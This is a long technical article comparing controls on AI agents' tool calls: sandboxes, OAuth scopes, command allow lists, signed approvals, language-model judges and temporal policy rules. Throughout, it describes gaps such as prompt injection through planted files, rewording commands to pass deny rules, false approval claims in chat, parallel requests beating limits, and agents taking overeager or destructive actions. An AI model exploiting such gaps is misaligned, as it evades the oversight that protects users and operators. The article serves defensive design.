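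The division is less clear than this suggests. Google's documentation, by Ansari's own account, sets quotas for a code-execution sandbox, and AWS sells the isolated runtime that Brooker describes. Responsibility can also vary within one company. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, as of September 2026, says customers who connect their own environments should isolate workloads, for example in virtual machines, and restrict outgoing traffic. It also recommends credential injection for outside services. One key must still be in the environment, where the agent's code can read it, so OpenAI limits that key to connecting environments.

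## The case for permissions and human approval

A sandbox limits where a program can connect, but the program's credential determines what it can do there. A service that stores data already controls what each employee may do with it. Advocates of permissions argue that the service should also control what agents may do, because it holds the records and receives every request, whatever route the request took. They add that a person should confirm the few actions that are hard to undo.

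At the shop, this works best if the payment service enforces the refund rules itself. It can refuse the $700 refund and add up the $400 refunds from its own ledger. The shop can also run the agent's shell under an operating system account that cannot read the customer file. The script then cannot upload the file, even with an open network connection. But a shop that rents its payment service from another company can use only the permissions that company offers, which are often much coarser.

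### Rights granted in advance

A role is a named set of rights, such as "refund agent", that an administrator can give to many accounts. An agent that works for a particular person often gets its rights through OAuth, a standard that gives an application limited access to a service without the user's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how MCP uses OAuth, though support for it is optional.

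Suppose an employee who can issue refunds and close accounts connects an assistant to the payment server. The server rejects the assistant's first request and lists the scopes the request needs, which are short labels for rights, such as `refunds:write`. The assistant's software opens the employee's browser at an authorization server, which issues tokens. The employee agrees, and the assistant receives a token with only the `refunds:write` scope, so it can issue refunds on the employee's behalf but can't close accounts. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?*, from a company that sells login software, adds that these tokens are short-lived, so a thief could use a stolen one only briefly.

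Delegation suits an employee's assistant better than the shop's customer-service agent. A customer has no right to issue refunds and so can't delegate that right to the agent. The agent can look up orders with the customer's rights, which keeps it away from other people's orders, but it has to use the shop's rights to issue refunds. Hardy's confused deputy problem therefore remains for refunds.

### A scope has no amount

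The scope `refunds:write` lets its holder refund $3 or $3,000. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard from the body that maintains OAuth, explains that scopes are enough for a request to read somebody's profile but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. It lets applications send structured details, which for the shop might be:

```json
{
  "type": "refund",
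  "order": "A-1042",
  "account": "C-318",
  "max_amount": "500.00"
}
```

The payment service still has to read these details and enforce them. If it recognises only scopes, a gateway can add the limit. One of AWS's sample rules permits transfers by callers with the scope `payment:process` when the amount is below $10,000, so one request can succeed and the next fail with the same token. This rule is stateless, like the shop's Cedar rule.

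### Rights that outlast the task

An agent can start with few scopes and request more as it needs them, which MCP calls step-up authorization. When a token lacks a scope, the server should reply roughly as follows:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write"
```

The client then requests a new token with its old scopes plus the new one, to keep the rights it needs for other operations, so the agent's rights accumulate. Step-up also applies only when a scope is missing. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, and MCP gives the server no standard way to require a fresh confirmation from a person.

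*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, a system that needs a written contract for each task and withdraws a right when the part of the task that justified it ends. In the paper's main example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. The contract gives the agent the first file at the start, makes the second available on request, and forbids a nearby file of packaging notes. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues a handle, which is a reference that works only for that file and that part of the task. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the model's options. The model can't extend or close a grant by claiming to have finished, because PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test run that PORTICO itself started.

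To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused all ten times and the other version always allowed it. This was almost certain, since the second version lacked the component that would have refused. A more informative follow-up used six constructed cases in which the model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old right, for example to write a file or contact an outside host. Without revocation it did so every time, and with PORTICO it never succeeded. The cases show that a leftover right can be dangerous, but they don't measure how often an attacker would find one.

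Revocation also reduces the number of runs the agent finishes. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted resources. Part of that gap comes from grants that were too narrow. A smaller comparison on real software projects better isolates the effect of revocation: the agent finished 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when rights lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew a right too early and gave the agent no way to regain it. The paper didn't measure how long contracts take to write, and PORTICO's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it.

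A contract would be easier to write for refunds, because they all have the same form. The right to refund order A-1042 could end when the payment service confirms that the refund was paid. If an agent tried to refund that order five times, this rule would stop four of the refunds, but it would not stop the agent from refunding five different orders.

### Testing whether a right is needed

An agent may also hold rights it never needed. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by taking rights away one at a time. The system examines the project instruction files that coding agents read, such as `AGENTS.md`, where an attacker can plant a demand for extra access.

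In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's instruction file tells it to upload an archive to an outside machine first. A language model translates that instruction into permissions to read the archive, run a copying program and connect to the machine. Aletheia runs the task once with all the permissions and once without each of them. The instructions stay the same throughout, and a sandbox enforces the difference. Let *P* be the full set of permissions, and *A*(*P*) the actions it allows:

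```
p is unnecessary  ⇔  the result with P passes the tests
                     and the result with P − {p} passes the tests
                     and A(P − {p}) ⊊ A(P)
```

The last condition requires that removing *p* reduces what the agent can do. For example, removing the right to read the archive changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder that contains it.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. However, the test used one model and the same task for every file, renaming one function. Renaming needs very little access, so almost any request for more looks unnecessary, including a legitimate one to publish a release. The low rate of false alarms probably means most of the harmless files called for little access. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a permission they flag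 may be useful for another task.

The shop could apply the same method by having its agent prepare several old weekly reports on a test system without access to the customer file. If the reports come out right, the shop can remove the agent's access to the file before any script tries to upload it.

### Allow, ask and deny lists

A coding agent can run almost any program through its shell tool, so permission for the tool as a whole would be too broad. Permission systems for these agents therefore sort commands by their text. Claude Code's settings could contain these lists:

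```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(curl *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(git *)", "Bash(sh weekly_report.sh)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, and an asterisk matches any text. Claude Code checks the deny list, then the ask list, then the allow list, and applies the first match. It therefore asks before running `git push`, which sends code to a server, even though the allow list covers every git command. According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent checks the allow list before it asks, so equivalent lists would let it push without asking. A team that copies its rules from one product to the other could lose a safeguard without seeing an error. Codex applies the strictest matching rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file.

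Claude Code and Codex both split simple chains of commands and check each command separately. Permission for `git add` therefore doesn't cover `git add . && rm -rf /`, which would also delete the machine's files. If a script uses features such as variables or redirection, Codex checks the whole script as a single command.

A command's text is still a poor guide to its effect. A ban on `git push` doesn't stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program and recommends the sandbox for that purpose. The lists above have a similar gap, because they forbid `curl` but allow `sh weekly_report.sh`, and that script may run `curl`.

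If a command needs approval, Claude Code shows it to the user with a short description. The user can refuse, approve it once, or approve it and choose not to be asked again. For `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the last choice saves a rule that approves the command in advance, with any arguments, in all future sessions on that project.

### What an approval must be tied to

Suppose a supervisor approves a $700 refund for order A-1042, and the agent then sends $900 to another account. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar by tying the code a payer enters to the amount and payee on the screen, so that changing either one invalidates the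 code.

A gateway can do this for the refund by holding the call and storing a record:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "ap-204",
  "action": { "tool": "issue_refund", "order": "A-1042",
              "account": "C-318", "amount": 700 },
  "approver": "supervisor-7",
  "nonce": "f3a9c1",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T14:10:00Z",
  "used": false
}
```

The gateway writes the question for the supervisor from the stored action, because the agent's summary could leave something out. The supervisor's phone then signs a fingerprint of the record, which includes a nonce, a random value used only once. When the agent asks for the refund again, the gateway checks the signature and the expiry time, marks the record as used and pays the stored refund. A request for $900 fails because it has a different fingerprint, and a second request for $700 fails because the approval covered only one payment.

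Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent frameworks and found that someone could change an action between approval and execution in half of the cases where they could measure this. Several frameworks would also run an approved action twice if the program returned to an earlier saved state.

Even a well-designed approval step can't stop an action that doesn't require approval. If only refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval, the agent can issue five $400 refunds without it.

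### How carefully people read prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user. A model that reviewed those 720 in the user's place refused only 7, so even a reviewer that doesn't get tired can approve about 99% of requests.

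Planting a dangerous command is a better test of human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in one approval prompt per session, substituted a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss most of them.

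People also avoid prompts by granting more than they need to. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 user study, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules covered Python or another interpreter, which can run any code. Trębacz and colleagues found one configuration that always let Codex start a second copy of itself without restrictions.

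*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A supervisor shown only `sh weekly_report.sh` would have the same problem.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than because they trust it more. A long run of approvals may therefore be a poor reason for a product to ask less often.

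### Rare and specific questions

Defenders of human approval can reply that these findings concern badly designed approval prompts. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some surely wanted a different design and had no safety concern, so the figure is better evidence that users pay attention than that they judge security well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line, while plans and previews of edits give the user more to judge.

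The options in an approval prompt also matter, because users can grant a narrow permission only if the prompt offers one. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a system whose "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary, whereas an ordinary prompt would grant permission for the whole tool. Participants gave limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts. The study had 16 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

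The shop can make its approval requests rare and specific. If it requires approval only for refunds above $500, and three of its 300 daily refunds exceed that amount, a supervisor answers three requests a day, each showing the order, the account and the price of the item. Anthropic now favours automated checks for most work but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

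This works for refunds because each has an amount, so a one-line rule can select the large ones. Shell commands have no comparable number. A person at OpenAI could easily have considered the 7 commands that the reviewing model refused, but a list of command prefixes could not have picked them out of the 720.

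## The case for a language model as judge

Permissions determine which tools an agent may use, and some also limit the arguments, but they don't determine whether a particular call fits what the user asked for. Progent addresses this by having a model write rules for each task. But advocates of judge models argue that no fixed condition can capture everything people said and meant, so a second language model should read the conversation and decide on each call. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's version gives up determinism for expressivity compared with traditional security systems.

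### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026 Google was offering such a judge in preview, called semantic governance policies. Its Agent Gateway is the enforcement point, and a separate policy engine, which runs the judge, is the decision point. The gateway sits between the agent and both its model and its tools. When the model proposes a refund, the gateway intercepts the response before the harness receives it, looks up the rules for that agent and sends the proposal to the engine. According to Google Cloud, the judge reads the user's current request, the earlier conversation, the rules, the list of available tools and the proposed calls. Because the gateway intercepts the model's response, the judge can also check calls to local tools, such as the shop's shell.

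A call has to pass two checks. One compares it with what the user asked for. If an employee asks for a summary of a calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the judge refuses, even if no rule mentions email. The other compares the call with rules in plain English. With the shop's limit in place of Google's $80, one of Google's examples becomes:

```
Accept refund requests only where the amount is $500 or less.
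```

The engine doesn't translate this sentence into Cedar or any other policy language. The judge reads it afresh for every refund.

If the call passes, the response reaches the agent unchanged. Otherwise the engine replaces the response with a denial message, so the harness does not run the refund. The message normally includes the judge's reason, but the shop can write its own message instead, as Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains. The engine logs each verdict with its reason and the number of tokens used. In dry-run mode, it logs verdicts without blocking anything.

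The intent check is on by default, but it can't enforce the shop's refund limit. Like Progent's generated rules, it is based on the customer's request, and a $700 refund matches that request.

### A finance agent's three calls

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority".

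The agent first proposes an email to the company's controller, and the judge allows it. It then proposes one to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account, and the judge refuses because of the rule. Finally, the agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The judge refuses the deletion because the user never asked for it.

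A Cedar rule could compare the investor's address with the company's domain, but it has no general way to distinguish an email about quarterly results from a lunch invitation. The team would have to block all outside email or accept that results might leak. The deletion is even harder for a fixed rule to handle, because the user might legitimately request it the next day. The three chosen cases show which questions the judge can take on, but not how often it is wrong.

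The judge's input also has to include the fact that the earnings release hasn't happened yet. Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, advises putting such facts in the agent's system instructions, which the judge uses along with the conversation and the rules. Sehrawat also warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, and that the engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. A team has to turn streaming off before relying on the judge.

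### What counts as approval

Google Cloud advises writing rules that state exact limits and use the tool's own parameter names. It gives "Keep the duration to a reasonable amount of time" as an example of a bad rule. This advice somewhat weakens the case for plain English, because a rule that sets an exact limit on a named parameter is usually easy to write in Cedar too.

In another, more worrying example from Google, a rule forbids a marketing agent to start a campaign without a manager's explicit approval. An employee writes in the chat that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval. Google presents this as correct behaviour, although nobody has confirmed the approval with the vice president. If the shop's rule made an exception for refunds that a supervisor had approved, a customer could simply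 claim that approval in the chat. The shop should leave out the exception and use the signed approval record described earlier.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this the default on most plans in August 2026. The user's deny and ask rules still run first. The classifier reviews most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but not file reads and edits inside the project.

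The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same input again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
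| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrong blocks, but it also lets some dangerous actions back through. Overeager actions go beyond what the user authorised in an attempt to be helpful. The estimate of how often they are missed is based on only 52 examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

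In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. Judging consent is supposed to be a language model's advantage over a fixed rule, so these misses matter more than one would expect from their number.

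A wrong block usually does little harm, because Claude is told the reason for it and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Later figures vary widely with the test, partly because a clearly dangerous command is much easier to judge than a plausible step that goes slightly too far. In the study in which paid testers rejected 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An outside stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found a miss rate of 81%, partly because it counted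 actions that never go to the classifier.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without it. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded more often without a judge, at a rate of 19.03% with full access, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. But Auto-review works together with a sandbox, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the judge.

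### A judge that reads the attacker's text

One objection is that the judge is also a language model, so text that misled the agent may mislead the judge too if the judge reads it. At the shop, the attacker may even be the customer, and Google's judge checks the call against the request the customer wrote.

Anthropic restricts what the classifier reads. Claude Code removes tool results from its input, along with everything the agent has written except the tool calls. If a file instructs the agent to send a project's passwords to an outside address for validation, the classifier never reads that instruction. It receives the user's request and a command to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. Removing the agent's own text also prevents the agent from arguing to the classifier that an action is safe. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the removed text made the classifier worse at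 catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Because of this restriction, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up.

Some untrusted text can still reach the classifier, which reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions. Anthropic notes that a line such as "never force push" in this file influences both the agent and the classifier. A downloaded project could include a more permissive line. The user's own messages can also carry an attack, like the pasted prompt in Anthropic's February test. For such cases, Claude Code has rules that block an action even if the user asks for it. By default, these rules prohibit sending secrets outside, but the classifier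 still has to recognise that a command does so.

### Delay and replacement

A judge also takes time. PolicyGuard, a system for agents that work under a written company policy, uses a strong language model to turn the policy into a checklist for each tool. Whenever the agent proposes a call that would change data, a verifier model reads the whole dialogue and applies the checklist. For *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) reimplemented PolicyGuard and ran it on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. Average running time rose by 74%, and the verifier made 347 decisions in 250 simulated conversations.

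Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival system, which compiles policies into fixed rules, and a reimplementation may be slower than the original. A language model also played the customer in these simulations. Real customers take longer to type, so the same delay would be a smaller share of a real conversation. The delay would be much more noticeable in a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls with nobody typing. The judge also uses tokens on every decision. In Google's sample log, approving one refund took 1,859 tokens.

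Yu and colleagues report that PolicyGuard's quality fell when its developers replaced the verifier model. Providers replace models often. Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the table above, and Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5 as the default, so those rates describe an earlier version of the product. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions, using built-in rules that can differ from the ones a user can print. The effect of a team's plain-English rules may therefore change even if the team keeps them under version control and nobody edits them. The team can rerun a set of test calls after each model change, but only if it knows the model has changed.

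### Different failures

Defenders of judges can accept all this and still argue that judges and fixed rules fail on different calls. The three test actions partly support this claim.

For the $700 refund, the judge is a worse choice than Cedar. It will probably apply a clear $500 limit correctly, but Cedar always does, and much faster. Google's engineering advice is to enforce transaction limits with deterministic checks at the gateway, as reported in Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.

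The judge is more likely than a stateless rule to handle the five $400 refunds correctly. Google's judge reads the earlier conversation, so under a limit of $1,000 in refunds per session, it could add up the amounts and refuse the third refund. But it would have to find every refund and add them correctly, so a running total in a database is safer.

The result for the script depends on who wrote it. Anthropic instructs Claude Code's classifier to evaluate the contents of a script that the agent wrote in the session, because those contents appear in an earlier tool call. The classifier could therefore catch the upload. If somebody else had added the upload to `weekly_report.sh`, the classifier would receive only the command, as a gateway would. The judge has its clearest advantage in cases outside the three test actions, such as the investor's email, where the call breaks no limit but its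 meaning is a problem.

### Running both

Fixed rules and a model judge work best together if a call needs approval from both. The judge then can't override the refund limit by wrongly approving a call, and if it wrongly refuses one, the only harm is that a legitimate call is blocked. Google's *Driving Developer Excellence* describes this arrangement, in which one gateway applies fixed access rules and plain-language rules to the same traffic and refuses by default.

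AWS's gateway lets a Cedar rule call a model directly. The model belongs to Bedrock Guardrails, a service that scores text from 0 to 1 for categories such as violence, prompt injection or personal data. It doesn't judge whether a call fits the user's request, so it covers less than Google's judge. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested a rule that withholds any response containing an email address, shown here with shortened names:

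```
suppressOutput (principal, action == ..., resource == ...)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(["EMAIL"], [context.output.text])
    .maxConfidenceScore()
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

The gateway obtains the score, which is inexact, and Cedar makes an exact comparison between it and the threshold. Under another rule, Jinno sent the same violent threat in Japanese four times, and the gateway blocked it three times, probably because the score fluctuated around the threshold. AWS's log-only mode lets a team collect scores from real traffic before it picks a threshold.

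A `suppressOutput` rule runs after the tool has acted, so it can keep a customer's address out of a response but can't reverse a refund. To block a call before it runs, the shop needs a `forbid` rule, which can use the same kind of score. Cedar ignores an ordinary rule that it can't evaluate, but when the gateway couldn't evaluate one of Jinno's guardrail rules, it refused the request.

Claude Code sensibly applies deny rules before the classifier, but it also applies narrow allow rules first, which can leave a gap. If a user has already allowed `sh weekly_report.sh`, the command runs without the classifier's review. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends those allow rules in auto mode and sends the commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

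## Is one tool call enough to judge by?

Cedar's rules are fast and easy to analyse because each decision depends only on the current call. For the same reason, they allow all five $400 refunds, even though the $2,000 total exceeds the $1,000 session limit. The rules can stay stateless if the payment service enforces that limit using its ledger.

An email is harder to handle that way. As Palumbo and colleagues point out, a call to `send_email` may be harmless if the body depends only on a public document, but a leak if it depends on an untrusted document and a sensitive file. The mail service has no record of what the agent read before it wrote the body. A stateless rule could also allow every call in the cases described in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). One agent looks up a customer and then transfers money to an account number it made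 up. Another executes dozens of trades in a loop and exceeds a risk limit. A third approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

### Dogwood: conditions on past events

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar, in August 2026. Brooker, whose refund rule in January was stateless, helped write the announcement. Every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood, which, like Cedar, denies by default and gives `forbid` rules priority. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause for conditions that refer to earlier events.

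According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AWS's gateway records a request event when it authorizes a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. All three contain the call's arguments, and a response event also contains the tool's output.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes four operators for conditions on these events:

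- `formerly` tests whether something happened within a period, for example whether the agent looked up an order in the hour before refunding it.
- `count_within` counts matching events, so the shop could limit the number of refunds.
- `count_distinct_within` counts different values. The shop could use it to stop a session from paying refunds to more than one account.
- `sum_within` adds up a value, such as the amount refunded.

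These are shorthand for longer formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events and time. The documentation for AWS's gateway covers `formerly`, counts and sums, and adds `since`, which tests whether a condition has held ever since an earlier event. In simplified notation, the shop's session limit could look like this:

```
forbid issue_refund
when temporal {
  total = sum of input.amount over this session's
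          issue_refund requests in the past 24h
  total > 1000
}
```

The rule adds up the amounts of the refunds requested in the last 24 hours of the session. The full formula also marks each event's place in the history, so that several refunds of $400 count separately. The sum includes the current request, so it is $400 at the first refund, $800 at the second and $1,200 at the third, which the rule refuses. The refused refund becomes an error event and doesn't count towards the total, so the agent could still pay a refund of $200.

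A rule can also compare a call's arguments with the output of an earlier call. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned earlier in the session. At the shop, a similar rule would stop a refund to an account number that came from a planted sentence or that the model had invented. If the agent looked up two customers and confused them, the rule would still allow the refund, because either account number would match.

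### Three transfers at once

A model can request several calls together, and this can defeat a rule that works when calls run one after another. InfoQ reports an example from AWS's announcement, in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000, and all three requests arrive before any transfer finishes. One version of the rule adds up response events, which exist only for completed transfers. The other adds up request events. If each version also counts the transfer it is checking, the totals are:

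| Check | Completed transfers plus this one | Verdict | All requested transfers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $2,000 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

The two rules differ by a single word, but the first version lets $6,000 leave the account. A team could easily miss the mistake in testing, because both versions refuse the third transfer if the test agent waits for each one to finish. The middleware shown earlier avoided this error by adding each refund to the total before paying it.

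AWS's gateway handles only one authorization request per session at a time. This keeps the sum of requests accurate, since two checks can't run against the same old total. The sum of responses can still be out of date, because a slow transfer may still be running when the next check begins.

Counting requests has a smaller drawback. If the payment service rejects a $400 refund that the gateway has authorized, the $400 stays in the total and may block a legitimate refund later. For a limit on losses, overcounting is better than undercounting.

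The same problem seems to affect AWS's sample rule for single-use approvals. The rule permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. It has to use response events, because otherwise the current request would block itself. But if the agent requests two transfers together after one approval, neither has completed when the gateway checks the other, so both should pass. The signed approval record described earlier avoids this because the gateway marks the record as used before paying.

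### What a record of the past costs

Dogwood's verdicts depend on an event log that operators must keep accurate. According to InfoQ, operators need trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. They also need a policy for deleting old events, because a history of tool calls contains sensitive data. AWS says its open-source interpreter is for testing the language, not for authorizing calls in production.

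AWS's gateway keeps the log, but its users have to define what a session is. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new identifier starts a new count, so AWS warns that the limit is not a security control against a determined caller. If the shop's harness sets the identifier, an injected instruction can't change it, but a customer can still open ten chats and receive $1,000 in each. The payment service's ledger is a better place for a limit per customer, because it covers all of that customer's sessions.

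Adding or changing a temporal rule also resets the count, because AWS's gateway ends every active session and makes callers start again with an empty history. A customer who had already received $800 could then receive another $1,000. AWS's documentation and its August post also conflict on what happens when a request has no session identifier. According to the documentation, the request fails, but according to the post, the gateway generates an identifier. If the post were right, a harness that omitted the identifier would start a new history with every call and never reach the limit, so the shop should test this case.

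A longer log can also take longer to evaluate. AWS limits this delay by allowing at most 25 temporal rules per policy engine, three temporal operators per rule and a 24-hour window. The delay is probably the least important of these drawbacks. In tests with 32 agents running at once, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of 0.72 milliseconds for decisions that used an agent's whole history, although the tests used customer-service conversations, not sessions that lasted for days.

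Losing Cedar's formal analysis is more serious. Dogwood turns each temporal condition into an extra field and fills it in from the log before Cedar evaluates the rule. To prove what the rule permits, a solver would also have to account for every history that could make the field true, which Cedar's tools can't do. AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for this reason.

The examples in AWS's August post show how much such a check could help. One rule is supposed to cap a session's trades at $60,000, but it adds up amounts from requests for market prices, so trades never raise the total. Another is supposed to require that a trade use a portfolio returned by an earlier lookup, but it compares the client's profile number instead. A reader would have to compare each rule with its description to find these mistakes.

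Replaying past calls can catch some errors that no proof covers. A replay would quickly expose a cap that no trade can reach, provided the recording included a session that should have exceeded it. Greenlight, a service that AWS has released in preview, uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). It can send its rules to AWS's gateway or to Strands Box, an agent sandbox that AWS built on Dogwood.

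NVIDIA has prioritized policy analysis. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) cites exact policy comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar and leaves temporal policies for later.

### FORGE: what influenced an action

With Dogwood, the shop could forbid outside email after the agent has read a confidential file. But the order of events alone is a poor guide to what an email contains. If several agents share a session and one reads a salary file, the rule would block another agent's email about opening hours, even if the second agent had received nothing from the first.

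Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, which first circulated under the name PCAS, to record influence as well as order. It keeps an event graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. The edges follow a happens-before relation, an idea that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978 for networks of computers without a common clock. It has three sources:

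- Events from the same agent or component follow the order in which it produced them.
- A message comes before anything its recipient does after receiving it.
- A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before any event that uses it.

A chain of these links can also connect two events. If no chain connects them, FORGE treats them as concurrent, whatever their timestamps. In the example above, no chain leads from the salary file to the email about opening hours, so the file doesn't affect the verdict.

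FORGE's rules are in Datalog, Rego's ancestor. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads it, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. When FORGE intercepts the email, it has these facts, with descriptive names in place of the paper's event numbers:

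```
UntrustedInput(vendor_doc).
SensitiveInput(secret_file).
ExternalSend(email).
DependsOn(email, vendor_doc).
DependsOn(email, secret_file).
```

The policy has five rules. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
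```

The engine applies them until it can derive nothing new:

```
1. Tainted(vendor_doc)      it is an untrusted input
2. HasSecret(secret_file)   it is a sensitive input
3. Tainted(email)           the email depends on vendor_doc, and step 1
4. HasSecret(email)         the email depends on secret_file, and step 2
5. Deny(email)              the email goes outside, and steps 3 and 4
```

FORGE therefore blocks the email. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, step 4 would fail and the email could go out. If the agent had summarized the secret file and based the email on the summary, the label would pass through the summary to the email, because the second rule for `HasSecret` refers to itself. Cedar can't follow a chain of unknown length because it has no general loops.

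The derivation doesn't examine the email's text, so FORGE would block a one-line greeting too. FORGE has to treat a model's output as dependent on every message in the history the model received, since nobody can tell from outside which messages the model used. For a single agent with one long conversation, the graph therefore adds little to a flag that records whether the agent has read anything secret. The graph is more useful when several agents exchange messages, or when a model receives only part of the history.

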